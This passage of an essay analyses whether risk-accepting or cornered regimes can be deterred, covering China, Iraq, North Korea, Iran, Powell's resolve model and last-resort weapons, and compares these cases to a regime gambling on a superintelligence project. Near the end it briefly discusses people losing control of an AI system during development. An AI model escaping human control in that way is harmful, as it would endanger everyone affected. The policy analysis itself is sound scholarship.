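One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace his search for a way to prevent it. Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear plants. He raised the problem with Khrushchev in 1961, and American officials later sounded out Moscow about joint action, but the Soviets weren't interested. The CIA and the Pentagon studied air strikes and a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

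In 1963, after all this had begun, State Department planner Robert Johnson made the first careful study of what China would do with a bomb. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless it was under serious attack, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach America. He expected China's leaders to use the bomb mainly to impress their neighbors and weaken American alliances in Asia.

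Johnson then examined the options for an attack. Bombers would need too many flights to destroy the plants, and a hundred-man sabotage team could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. A successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had understated the danger, because losing two or three large cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

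President Lyndon Johnson, who was facing an election and did not want a war with China, did not attack the plants. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, CIA analysts had predicted no test before the end of the year because they assumed that China would use plutonium. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant that Robert Johnson had believed was unfinished.

Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who expected China to be cautious were much closer to the truth than Kennedy was. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, calls Mao's China "far more 'rogue'" than Iraq, Iran or North Korea. China had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and threatened Taiwan, yet after its nuclear test it built few weapons and within a decade was almost an American ally. In *Article Review 1* (2010), Mueller endorses Gavin's earlier finding that China became, if anything, less aggressive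 once it had the bomb. China's 1969 ambush of a Soviet patrol is an exception.

### From "backlash states" to preemption

After the Cold War, American officials worried more about small hostile states. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, called Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya "backlash states" that defied international norms. He proposed containing them and pressing them to change, which assumed that they would respond to pressure.

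After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush argued in a June 2002 speech at West Point that containment could not work when unbalanced dictators could deliver weapons of mass destruction by missile or secretly give them to terrorists. His National Security Strategy that September said threats of retaliation were "less likely" to work on rogue leaders, not that they would never work. It proposed acting against rogue states' threats before they had fully formed. Gavin's *Blasts from the Past* argues that this policy rejected the lessons of 1964, when the United States faced a more frightening adversary and chose not to attack.

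The case for the claim had four premises:

1. Rogue leaders enjoy risk, or at least accept much more of it than others do.
2. They care little about their people, so a threat to kill their people does not move them.
3. They misread threats, so they may not realize that they are about to provoke retaliation.
4. They may give weapons to terrorists, who have no territory to retaliate against.

Clearer warnings might deter a leader who misreads threats, but they would do much less to deter one who understands the danger and finds the odds acceptable.

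### The argument over Iraq

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, set out the case against relying on deterrence in his book *The Threatening Storm* (2002). He thought Saddam Hussein, though neither mad nor suicidal, was a gambler who persuaded himself that dangerous plans would succeed and whose advisers were too frightened to correct him. Saddam had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and both wars had gone disastrously for Iraq. Pollack feared that if Saddam had a nuclear weapon, he would believe the United States would not dare to stop his next invasion.

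The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt replied in *An Unnecessary War* (2003) that Saddam had attacked only when he saw weakness. When he invaded Iran in 1980, its revolutionary government was calling for his overthrow and its army was in disarray. Before he invaded Kuwait in 1990, the American ambassador told him that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, so he had received no clear threat to defy. He used poison gas on Kurds and Iranians, who could not retaliate in kind. Morgan (2002), in *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*, likewise held that Saddam was "not beyond deterring".

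Mearsheimer and Walt's reply explains the invasion better than what followed. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, an American military study, examines separately why Saddam seized Kuwait and why he stayed after a vastly superior coalition had assembled to drive him out. A vague American signal may explain the first decision but not the second, because the threat was very clear by January 1991. Either he doubted that the coalition would fight, or he thought he could survive a defeat, which he did. His decision to stay fits the premise about misreading threats at least as well as the premise about enjoying risk.

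The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 did not settle the argument over whether Saddam could be deterred from using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because he turned out to have no stockpiles of them. But American forces captured millions of pages of his government's records, along with recordings of his meetings.

### Saddam's plans for a bomb

Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, draw on those records to argue that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons largely for offensive purposes. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), a shorter account of the same research from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quotes a 1978 speech in which he told military officials that Israel would threaten to use an atomic bomb if Arab armies advanced on it. If the Arabs had no bomb of their own, he said, "they will stop", but if they had one, they could threaten Israel in return and keep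 fighting with conventional weapons.

Saddam Hussein described his plan in more detail to senior colleagues on 27 March 1979, the day after Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty. He wanted to persuade the Soviet Union to supply a single nuclear weapon. Iraq would hold it back unless Israel attacked civilian sites in Iraq or Syria, while the Arab armies spent months retaking the land lost in 1967, a meter at a time. He thought a long war would favor them because they were larger and could bear more deaths.

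Both sides of the 2002 debate can find support in this evidence. Saddam treated Israel's bomb as a reason not to attack, as Mearsheimer and Walt would expect. But he wanted his own bomb as cover for a war, which is close to what Pollack feared. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. If each side is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, a smaller war can look safer. A leader who reasons this way relies on deterrence but may still cause a catastrophe if the war does not stay small.

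Saddam had not thought hard about the war against Israel that he described in 1979. Brands and Palkki call him an amateur strategist and point out that he never explained how he would supply an army so far from home, or why Israel would not take an assault on the Golan Heights as the start of an invasion and respond with nuclear weapons. He was speaking in private, which is a reason to believe him, but he had no nuclear weapons and no decision to make. Israel bombed his main reactor in 1981, and he never fought the war.

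Evidence from other Iraqi sources is mixed. During the war with Iran, Saddam told his inner circle that threatening to use a special weapon could achieve more than using it, according to a recording quoted in *The Saddam Tapes*, a review in Maclean's. He reasoned similarly in 1991, when he fired about forty conventional missiles at Israel and expected his chemical warheads, which he never used, to discourage a nuclear reply. Yet a military manual from July 1988, discussed by the Washington Institute, describes nuclear weapons as practical tools of war instead of a last resort. Iraq's officers may have been preparing for a kind of war that Saddam hoped to avoid, or he may have been less committed to holding the bomb in reserve than he sounded.

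### Suffering at home and weapons for terrorists

The premise that such leaders disregard their people is partly true. Mao's policies starved tens of millions of Chinese, and famine in North Korea in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands while the government maintained its army. Saddam told his officers in 1978 that an Arab bomb would finish Israel but an Israeli bomb "will not end the Arabs", much as Mao expected half of mankind to survive a nuclear war. Leaders who think like this will be harder to deter by threatening cities.

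Leaders who are indifferent to their population still have a good deal to lose. A nuclear war would probably destroy the army, the party and the police that keep a dictator in power, and might well kill him. According to Powell (whose model is described below), a leader would be literally undeterrable only if he preferred overwhelming retaliation to backing down. That is a much more extreme preference than indifference to the population.

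The fourth premise has the weakest evidence. No state is known to have given a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Mearsheimer and Walt argued that Saddam would have had no control over how terrorists used such a weapon and would have been an obvious suspect after an attack. The 9/11 Commission found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. But North Korea helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, and Iran has supplied missiles to armed groups across the Middle East. So such leaders share dangerous technology, but they seem to consider a nuclear weapon too valuable, or too easy to trace, to give away.

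### North Korea and Iran

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and had conducted five more tests by September 2017. In March 2010 a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and international investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. That November, North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. Both attacks were on an ally the United States had promised to defend, and they resemble, on a smaller scale, what Saddam had in mind.

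Nuclear weapons may not have caused these attacks, since North Korea carried out others long before its first nuclear test. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, and its agents blew up an airliner in 1987, killing 115 people. Both before and after the test, the government attacked but stopped short of war. In August 2017 Kim Jong Un considered firing missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory, then announced that he would watch American behavior a little longer. He accepts risks that most governments would refuse, but has kept them well below those of an invasion.

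Iran tests a different part of the claim, because it had no nuclear weapon when it entered its recent conflicts. In April 2024, after a strike on its consulate in Damascus, it fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons. It attacked again in October, so Israel's arsenal did not deter every direct attack. But Iran had signaled the April attack days in advance. After American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it also gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. The missiles killed nobody, and a ceasefire followed within a day. A government that wanted war whatever the consequences would have had little reason to give such warnings.

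Jervis, a scholar of misperception, suggested that it might be wise for the United States to accept an Iranian bomb and concentrate on deterring its use, which implies that he thought Iran's leaders could be deterred even with a bomb. President Obama had already rejected that course, telling the United Nations in 2012 that a nuclear-armed Iran could not be contained. The strikes of 2025 were an attempt to keep Iran from getting a bomb, so that the United States would not have to rely on deterring its use.

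### A crisis as a contest of resolve

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains how a rogue leader can be both rational and dangerous. He builds on Schelling's idea that nuclear powers press each other by letting the risk of disaster grow. Let w be the value a leader puts on prevailing in a crisis, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. If the leader stands firm at a risk r of disaster and the other side then gives way, the expected payoff is w(1 − r) − dr. Submitting gives −s. The largest risk worth running, which Powell calls the leader's resolve, is therefore:

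R = (w + s)/(w + d)

This is the same limit as in the single gamble on superintelligence, with submission in place of the status quo. Powell defines a rogue as a state that is more determined to prevail than an ordinary one, and so has a higher R. Some invented values show how much the stakes matter:

| Leader | w | s | d | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American president in a regional dispute | 1 | 1 | 99 | 2% |
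| Rogue leader in the same dispute | 5 | 5 | 95 | 10% |
| The same rogue leader, defending the regime | 5 | 90 | 95 | 95% |

Resolve exceeds 100% only when s exceeds d, and then no risk of disaster would make the leader back down. Powell finds "little evidence" that any rogue leader has resolve that high.

A crisis occurs only if the two sides are unsure whose resolve is greater. If they knew, the less resolute side would have no reason to run a risk and then lose. When they are unsure, each side raises the risk in the hope that the other will quit, as in an auction where both bidders must pay what the loser bid. Even then, they usually stop far below the highest risk they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, a state whose limit is 10%, facing a rival whose limit is equally likely to be higher or lower, runs only about a 1.5% risk. Going further would slightly improve its chance of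 winning, but not by enough to justify the extra danger.

Deterrence can fail between two rational leaders, and this is most likely when neither knows who is more determined. As an American president comes to see a rogue leader as increasingly determined, the risk of disaster first rises and then falls. It rises because it becomes harder to tell which side would give way. It falls once it is clear that the rogue leader would not, because the United States then stays out.

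That last result suggests why officials found rogue states so alarming. Powell quotes Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defense secretary, warning that such states could use nuclear blackmail to deter the United States from projecting force. Gavin thinks this fear explains much of American policy since 1945, because even a weak state with a bomb limits what the United States can do. But successful blackmail requires a leader who can judge what the other side fears, which fits poorly with the picture of a dictator who understands no threat.

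Missile defense was meant to restore American freedom of action. In Powell's model, a defense of effectiveness e reduces the loss from a disaster from d to (1 − e)d. With the values in the table, a defense that is 80% effective raises American resolve from 2% to about 9.6%, close to the rogue's 10%. A crisis is most dangerous when the two sides are nearly matched. Powell finds that because presidents would push harder in a crisis, improving the defense raises the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States until the defense is extremely good.

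The model assumes that leaders know their own interests and revise their beliefs sensibly as a crisis unfolds, but Saddam was frightening partly because he started two wars with little preparation and discouraged his advisers from arguing. A leader with moderate resolve and bad information could unintentionally run a greater risk than Powell's formula implies.

### Few cases and no comparable prize

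The historical record is short. China had nuclear weapons for the last twelve years of Mao's life, and North Korea has had them for about twenty. Neither used one in those 32 years. If such a leader had a 2% chance of using one in any given year, 32 years without use would still happen about half the time, and with a 9% chance, about one time in twenty. From this record we can rule out that these leaders were eager to use the bomb, but not that the yearly risk was high enough to be intolerable over a century.

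It is also hard to know what deterrence contributed. Gavin warns that the absence of war does not prove that nuclear weapons prevented it. Mueller doubts that there was much to prevent, since he thinks nobody in the Cold War was planning aggression on Hitler's scale. A leader deterred by a threat has good reason to deny it, and may leave no record of the attack he decided against.

The historical cases are not a fair sample. Saddam Hussein had the best-documented plan to fight a war under the protection of nuclear weapons, but he never got the chance because Israel bombed his reactor and the United States later overthrew him. If governments tend to stop the most alarming leaders before they get the bomb, the leaders who do get it will look more cautious than all those who sought it. The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction, because a leader whom everyone expects to be deterred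 may never provoke a crisis for historians to study.

Finally, none of these leaders stood to gain lasting supremacy. Saddam hoped for the Golan Heights and perhaps the West Bank, Kim for security and concessions, and Mao for time to build up his country. In Powell's formula, a rogue leader who values prevailing at 5 accepts up to a 10% risk of disaster. If he valued it at 95, as much as he dreaded disaster, the limit would be about 53%, and if he valued it nine times as much as that, about 91%. A leader's caution over smaller prizes doesn't show which of these limits would apply if he could gain supremacy.

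## Whether cornered regimes use their weapons of last resort

Mao, Saddam and the Kims kept most of their risks small while they still had a country to lose. A leader whose regime is about to fall has much less to protect and may still have a weapon that could do great harm. No leader in that position has had to decide whether to use a superintelligence, but several have had to decide whether to use nerve gas, nuclear weapons or the means to wreck an economy. The table compares nine cases, some more desperate than others. Israel recovered within days in 1973, and Russia in 2022 risked losing an army but not its government.

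| Case | Means available | Fate leaders expected | Orders | Obedience | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, nerve gas, 1944–45 | Thousands of tons of tabun | Defeat, then death | Keep producing; no known order to use it | Partial | None Hitler would take |
| Germany, demolition, 1945 | Explosives, retreating troops | Death | Destroy industry and transport | Partial | None Hitler would take |
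| Iraq, 1991 | Chemical and biological weapons | Survival, if the war stopped at Kuwait | Use them only under certain conditions; burn oil wells | Yes, for the wells | Retreat |
| Libya, 2011 | About ten tons of mustard agent | Victory or death | No known order | Untested | Exile, with an arrest warrant in the way |
| Syria, August 2013 | Over 1,000 tons of chemicals | A long war | Sarin attack; Assad's own role is unclear | Yes | Giving up the chemicals |
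| Syria, December 2024 | Remnants of the same program | Overthrow within days | No known order | The army was dissolving | Flight to Moscow |
| Israel, 1973 | A few nuclear weapons | Possible invasion | Prime minister refused to prepare a demonstration | Untested | Recovery at the front |
| Russia, autumn 2022 | Thousands of nuclear weapons | Loss of an army | No known order | Untested | Retreat across a river |
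| Iran, 2026 | Missiles, drones, control of a strait | Death in an air strike | Attack shipping and neighbors | Yes, perhaps too freely | Ceasefire |

### Germany's nerve gas and the order to destroy Germany

Nazi Germany had two nerve agents, tabun and sarin. Albert Speer, its armaments minister, described the debate over using them in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*. Hitler's political associates Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann wanted to use the gas. The generals thought the idea "utterly insane", because the Allies controlled the air and could gas unprotected German cities in return. In October 1944 Speer asked Hitler to let the nerve agent factories stop production, on the pretext that other industries needed the chemicals. Hitler refused, so Speer quietly cut off the factories' supplies, and production ended by January. But Germany had already made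 about 12,000 tons of tabun, so Hitler could still have ordered its use.

Hitler had asked about retaliation much earlier, at a meeting on 15 May 1943. The Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII* contains an account of it by Otto Ambros, a chemist who directed the official committee on poison gas. Hitler wanted to know what the other side had, and believed that only Germany had tabun. Ambros told him that other countries probably knew of tabun and could soon make more of it than Germany. Ambros was wrong, since the Allies discovered tabun only in 1945, but Britain and the United States could still retaliate with their plentiful older gases. In February 1943 Churchill had told his chiefs of staff that if Germany gassed the Russians, Britain would drench German cities with gas.

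Ambros also testified, according to PHDN, that he and Speer turned aside another proposal for gas warfare in August 1944. Both men were defendants when they testified and had a motive to claim credit for restraint. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives a different explanation. Early victories with conventional weapons and a shortage of raw materials had led Germany to neglect gas, and the armed forces also feared retaliation.

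By March 1945, fear for German cities can hardly have restrained Hitler. Speer warned him that the economy would last only four to eight weeks and urged him to help the population survive. Hitler replied that there was no reason to worry about the people's needs, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. On 19 March he ordered the destruction of all transport, industry and supplies that the enemy might use. *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, from German History in Documents and Images, includes the order and a letter in which Speer recalls Hitler telling him that the Germans left alive were the less valuable ones.

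Even so, no one has found an order to use the gas. The most likely reasons are practical. Germany had few aircraft and little fuel left to deliver gas, and the fighting had reached German towns. It is hard to believe that Hitler objected to gas on moral grounds, since his regime murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers.

Officials and officers carried out the demolition order only in part. Troops blew up many bridges, but most factories survived. Speer said he had used his ministry's role in the demolitions to obstruct them. Historians dispute this, and the encyclopedia article *Nero Decree* quotes Richard J. Evans calling Speer's recollection "pure invention". Mayors, factory owners and officers also had a motive to obstruct the order, because they expected to go on living in Germany after Hitler was dead.

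Open refusal was much rarer. The Nuremberg Trials Project records Speer saying that Hitler had frightened his close associates until they had no will of their own. People who could not argue with an order could still delay it, misread it or fail to send the explosives.

### One American warning, obeyed and ignored

Saddam's position in 1991 was much less hopeless, since he could end the war by leaving Kuwait. In early January he chose targets for Iraq's biological weapons, starting with Israeli cities, according to a CIA report that Daily Alert quotes. Iraq was to target American forces only if they attacked with unconventional weapons. When an adviser asked about chemical warheads for Iraq's missiles, Saddam approved them only in case of "great necessity", according to the Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. Iraqi officials later told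 UN inspectors that missile commanders had standing permission to fire the special warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad.

Iraqi forces fired no chemical weapons during the ground offensive that drove them out of Kuwait in four days. The CIA had thought them "virtually certain" to use such weapons if an offensive pushed them back, according to GulfLINK's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

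The historian David Palkki has set out three explanations, which the Washington Institute summarizes. Saddam may have feared an American nuclear strike, he may have feared that chemical attacks would turn a war for Kuwait into a war to overthrow him, or technical problems and American air power may have prevented an attack. Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells helps to distinguish between the first two. Before the war, President Bush had warned Saddam in a letter of a "terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons or destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops still set fire to more than 600 wells.

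Saddam burned Kuwait's oil wells but did not use chemical or biological weapons, and a general fear of American punishment cannot explain why he ignored only half of that warning. But Secretary of State James Baker had threatened, in a meeting with Iraq's foreign minister, to remove the regime specifically over chemical and biological attacks. Burning the wells was revenge that Saddam could expect to survive, and the smoke gave his troops some cover. Saddam also believed his weapons had deterred the coalition from going further than Kuwait, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after 2003. He may therefore have thought they protected him best while he kept them in reserve.

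Saddam Hussein was less careful with opponents who could not retaliate. In March 1991, after the ceasefire, Shia rebels took several southern cities and put the regime in greater danger than the coalition had. Iraqi officials later told American investigators that helicopters had dropped sarin bombs near Karbala. The bombs did little damage, and the army put down the revolt mainly with conventional weapons.

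### Gaddafi and Assad

Syria's attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta on 21 August 2013 followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. UN inspectors confirmed that rockets had delivered sarin, and estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. The rebels had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. President Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line", but smaller attacks since then had brought no military response. Bashar al-Assad's forces were not close to defeat, so the sarin attack was more a part of the ongoing war than a last resort.

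It is unclear who ordered the attack. German newspapers reported that intercepted calls showed commanders asking for permission to use chemical weapons and Assad's office refusing it for months. If the reports are accurate, subordinates may have gone further than Assad wanted. Officers can disobey by exceeding their orders, though studies of disobedience tend to focus on those who refuse terrible ones.

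When American air strikes seemed near, Assad accepted a Russian proposal to give up his chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and foreign governments removed and destroyed them. But he kept or rebuilt some of his program, and his air force used sarin again in April 2017.

There is no sign that Assad tried to use chemical weapons as his regime fell in 2024. Rebels broke out of northwestern Syria in late November and reached Damascus on 8 December, and Assad flew to Moscow. He may have had some chemical weapons left, since international inspectors later listed more than 100 sites that might be connected with them. But his soldiers were already going home, and a gas attack would have put his refuge in Russia at risk. Just before he left, he reportedly told commanders that help was coming, so the people who would have had to carry out a last attack did not have the same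 escape.

Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, but when a revolt began in February 2011 he still had about ten tons of mustard agent and a few hundred filled shells that he had hidden from inspectors. Foreign governments suggested exile, but in June the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest, which made a safe refuge harder to find. He refused to leave, and rebels killed him in October. Most of the agent was in bulk containers, which made it nearly useless to a retreating army. He may also have still hoped to win, since he promised victory until the end. His case shows that a leader with little prospect of survival does not always use the worst weapon he has, but it is weak evidence about whether he would have used a more usable one.

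### Israel in 1973 and Russia in 2022

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973, and by the next day Syrian tanks had broken through on the Golan Heights. Decades later, Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the Israeli ministers, told the historian Avner Cohen what he had heard from his minister. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, two ministers had objected, and Prime Minister Golda Meir had told Dayan to forget it. In this account, Dayan was frightened, but Meir had the final say. Seymour Hersh's book *The Samson Option* (1991) gives a more dramatic account in which Israel readied its warheads. Historians still disagree about how far any preparations went. The front held, and American arms soon arrived.

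In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces threatened to trap about 30,000 Russian troops near Kherson. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use a tactical nuclear weapon if the troops were trapped. American officials warned Moscow privately, and China and India spoke against nuclear use. In November the troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. Because they were never trapped, the outcome does not show whether the estimate was too high. A government that wanted to avoid nuclear use could either make the warning more frightening or make sure the troops could retreat.

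### Why a threat loses force and an exit restores it

A threat of punishment deters a leader to the extent that defying it is worse for the leader than giving in. Let a be the chance of surviving by holding back, b the chance of surviving after using the weapon, and L the value of survival to the leader. The leader's expected loss from using the weapon is L × (a − b). In the table, the leader values survival at 100 and revenge at 5, and so holds back when the expected loss is above 5.

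| The leader's position | a | b | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 90% | 2% | 88 |
| Cornered | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Cornered, facing a harsher threat | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| Offered exile only if he holds back | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| Offered exile whatever he does | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Even certain death after using the weapon does not deter the cornered leader, because he gives up only a 4% chance of survival by using it. A safe exit does deter him by raising the value of restraint, but only if it depends on restraint and he believes in it. If he could leave safely after using the weapon, he would give up nothing by using it. An arrest warrant, a history of broken promises or open talk of killing him can each lower the value of restraint again. This differs from gambling for resurrection because the leader need not expect the weapon to save him.

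Iran is a rare case in which one state's behavior can be compared before and after its leaders came to expect death. In 2024 and 2025 it gave warning before some of its largest missile attacks. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior officials (Middle East Institute, NUS, *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Pathways for the War with Iran* (2026), Iran then struck 22 merchant ships in two weeks and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most traffic, which had not happened even in the Tanker War of the 1980s.

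Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst, gives an explanation close to the arithmetic above in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*. He thinks the strikes persuaded Iran's surviving leaders that they were "dead men walking", with little to gain by playing safe. At the same time, the strikes removed Khamenei, whom Bucy considers a cautious influence, and moved power toward military hardliners. They also loosened control over military units. After attacks on Oman, which had been a mediator, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that isolated units were acting on general instructions given in advance, according to the Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). Killing a leader can thus remove someone who would have accepted a way out of the conflict, or who could have stopped the fighting after accepting one.

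Iran's surviving leaders accepted a ceasefire on 8 April. Clingendael partly credits a tacit nuclear threat that President Trump had made the day before. That threat would have meant little to men who were sure to die anyway, but the ceasefire gave them a way to live. In June the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, authorized a memorandum with the United States despite evident misgivings, Axios (2026) reported. By August, The Jerusalem Post was calling it defunct. Iran also used the closure of the strait to bargain, rather than as a parting act of revenge. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it charged tolls, let chosen ships through and gained leverage for negotiations, so it had something to trade for its safety.

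North Korea has tried to protect Kim Jong Un with a law of September 2022 that requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear weapons. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has 60 to 100 of these weapons and notes that it has since written its command arrangements into the constitution. The law makes a strike on Kim less attractive, but it also removes the chance for a living leader to decide against retaliating. In a war, a false report of Kim's death could be as dangerous as his actual death. Nobody can know whether officers would obey once he could no longer reward or punish them.

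### How well the explanations hold up

Fear of punishment best explains which enemies regimes attack with chemical weapons. Iraq and Syria used sarin on rebels who could not retaliate in kind, but Iraq did not use chemical weapons against an American-led army that could. This fear weakens as a regime nears its end, when outsiders most need it to restrain the regime.

Hope of survival explains more of the restraint. Saddam could withdraw to Iraq, Assad could flee to Moscow, Putin could pull his army back across the Dnipro, and Iran's leaders could stop fighting. But Hitler, the clearest example of a leader without hope, ordered the destruction of his own country. He may have held back his gas because it would not have helped him militarily, and that probably explains Libya's restraint as well. Military uselessness is not a dependable safeguard, however, because a leader who wants revenge may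 not care whether a weapon would change the war.

Disobedience visibly mattered only in Germany, but in most of the other cases leaders gave no order that anyone could refuse. Its effect could be larger than it looks, since a leader may avoid giving an order that he expects people to ignore. Norms seem to have restrained these leaders least. They mattered more to outsiders. The war in Syria had killed about 100,000 people before Ghouta, mostly by means other than gas, but the gas attack there brought the United States close to bombing.

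Nine cases are too few to establish how often cornered regimes use such weapons. Governments also keep their near misses secret, and the cases that become famous may be unusual.

### A stored weapon and an AI project compared

A regime that has stockpiled gas shells can use them as soon as it starts to fall, but a superintelligence project could serve as a last resort only if it were nearly finished by then. Some regimes get very little notice. Assad's government collapsed in less than two weeks, and Khamenei died on the first day of the 2026 war.

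The project also needs electricity, chips and skilled staff throughout, so people could stop it at many points. Speer's method would work well here, since someone could delay a shipment of parts or shut down a power line without confronting the leader. Rivals can also see and attack large datacenters, whereas they may never find a few hundred hidden shells. And a leader who wants revenge on particular enemies has weapons that are easier to aim than an uncontrolled AI.

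Other differences make the gamble more likely. The most important is that a stored weapon requires two decisions, one to make it and one to use it. Hitler insisted on making nerve gas but, as far as anyone knows, never ordered its use. With AI the first decision may be enough, because people could lose control of a system during development. A desperate leader could take that risk by letting thousands of people continue their work, without ordering an attack.

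Those people would also find it easier to obey. An order to blow up a town's waterworks offers its inhabitants nothing, but a project that might save the country gives them a reason to go on. From the summer of 1944, Speer visited about forty divisions and found soldiers who believed that a miracle weapon would soon guarantee victory. No such weapon existed, and he told the court that many Germans had died because of this belief, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project. Superintelligence is a more plausible promise, and its dangers are harder to see than those of gas. If AI systems come to do most of the research, there will also be fewer engineers to object.

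An unfinished AI project gives a leader something to exchange for safety, as Assad exchanged his chemical weapons in 2013. The bargain is harder to enforce, because a leader can hide a copy of a model's weights more easily than a thousand tons of chemicals. He may also doubt that the other side will keep its word. In March 2011, as NATO countries bombed Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Gaddafi had been tricked into disarming so that his country could be invaded.

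A cornered regime without an AI project can still threaten someone else's. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened data centers and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports that at the end of November Iran's top security official told CNN that AI facilities under construction would be targets. The regime already has the missiles for such an attack, which requires no advanced chips or skilled engineers.

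## Judging a foreign leader's appetite for risk from a distance

A government that counts on a rival's fear of losing control of AI needs to know whether that fear restrains the rival's leader. Analysts have to judge this from the leader's words, his actions before taking office, and other people's memories of him, because they cannot offer him a series of bets the way Tversky and Kahneman did with students.

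### Clinical profiles

In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency. He had never met Hitler, so he and his colleagues interviewed people who had, and interpreted what they heard using Freudian theory. Langer predicted that Hitler would most likely kill himself if Germany lost, and Hitler did so in April 1945. This is the method's most famous success, but Hitler had talked of suicide before, and one correct forecast cannot show how often such forecasts are right.

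The CIA later set up a permanent center for this work under the psychiatrist Jerrold Post. Before the Camp David talks of September 1978, President Carter asked to be "steeped in the personalities" of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Post (1979) writes in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* that his staff read secret reports and published biographies but learned most from American officials who had dealt with the leaders in person, because diplomatic cables seldom recorded impressions of a leader's personality. Few officials knew Begin, so the staff relied on his memoirs, in which he describes arguing with his Soviet jailers about details of Soviet law.

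The profile of Sadat described a man who hated detail, saw himself as a grand strategist and would make tactical concessions for a larger goal. After his visit to Jerusalem in 1977 he began to say "I" much more often and reportedly refused to accept bad news. The analysts called this his "Nobel Prize complex" and suggested that it gave negotiators leverage.

After 13 days with the two men, Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of their profiles. This is good evidence that the profiles were accurate and helped him negotiate, but weaker evidence that a profile can predict how much danger a leader will accept, since nobody at Camp David had to find that out. Profiles also take time to prepare. In spring 1977, Post's staff were drafting one of Shimon Peres, whom they expected to become Israel's prime minister, when Begin won the election.

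Post's best-known judgment about risk concerned Saddam Hussein. Brookings' *Jerrold Post, one of the CIA's truly great innovators*, written by a former colleague, describes Post as relentless in pressing his views of leaders he had often never met. In December 1990, by then a professor, he told Congress that Saddam was neither mad nor suicidal, had often reversed course to survive, and would be very dangerous if cornered. Saddam stayed in Kuwait and fought. The profile is consistent with that, but it would have been equally consistent with a retreat, so it was little help in predicting his most important decision, whether to withdraw.

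### Coding a leader's words

Other methods replace the clinician's judgment with counting. Political scientist Margaret Hermann's Leadership Trait Analysis scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, focus on tasks rather than relationships, distrust of others, and bias toward one's own group. Hermann prefers interviews to speeches, since aides write speeches, and recommends using at least fifty answers of a hundred words or more. To score conceptual complexity, the coder compares how often the leader uses words such as "possibly" and "trend" with how often they use words such as "absolutely" and "certainly". Analysts then compare the leader's score with those of other heads of government.

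The seven traits do not include willingness to take risks. Hermann expects leaders who score high on both need for power and belief in control to challenge the constraints around them. This is related to risk-taking, but it can also describe a leader who does so only when success is nearly certain.

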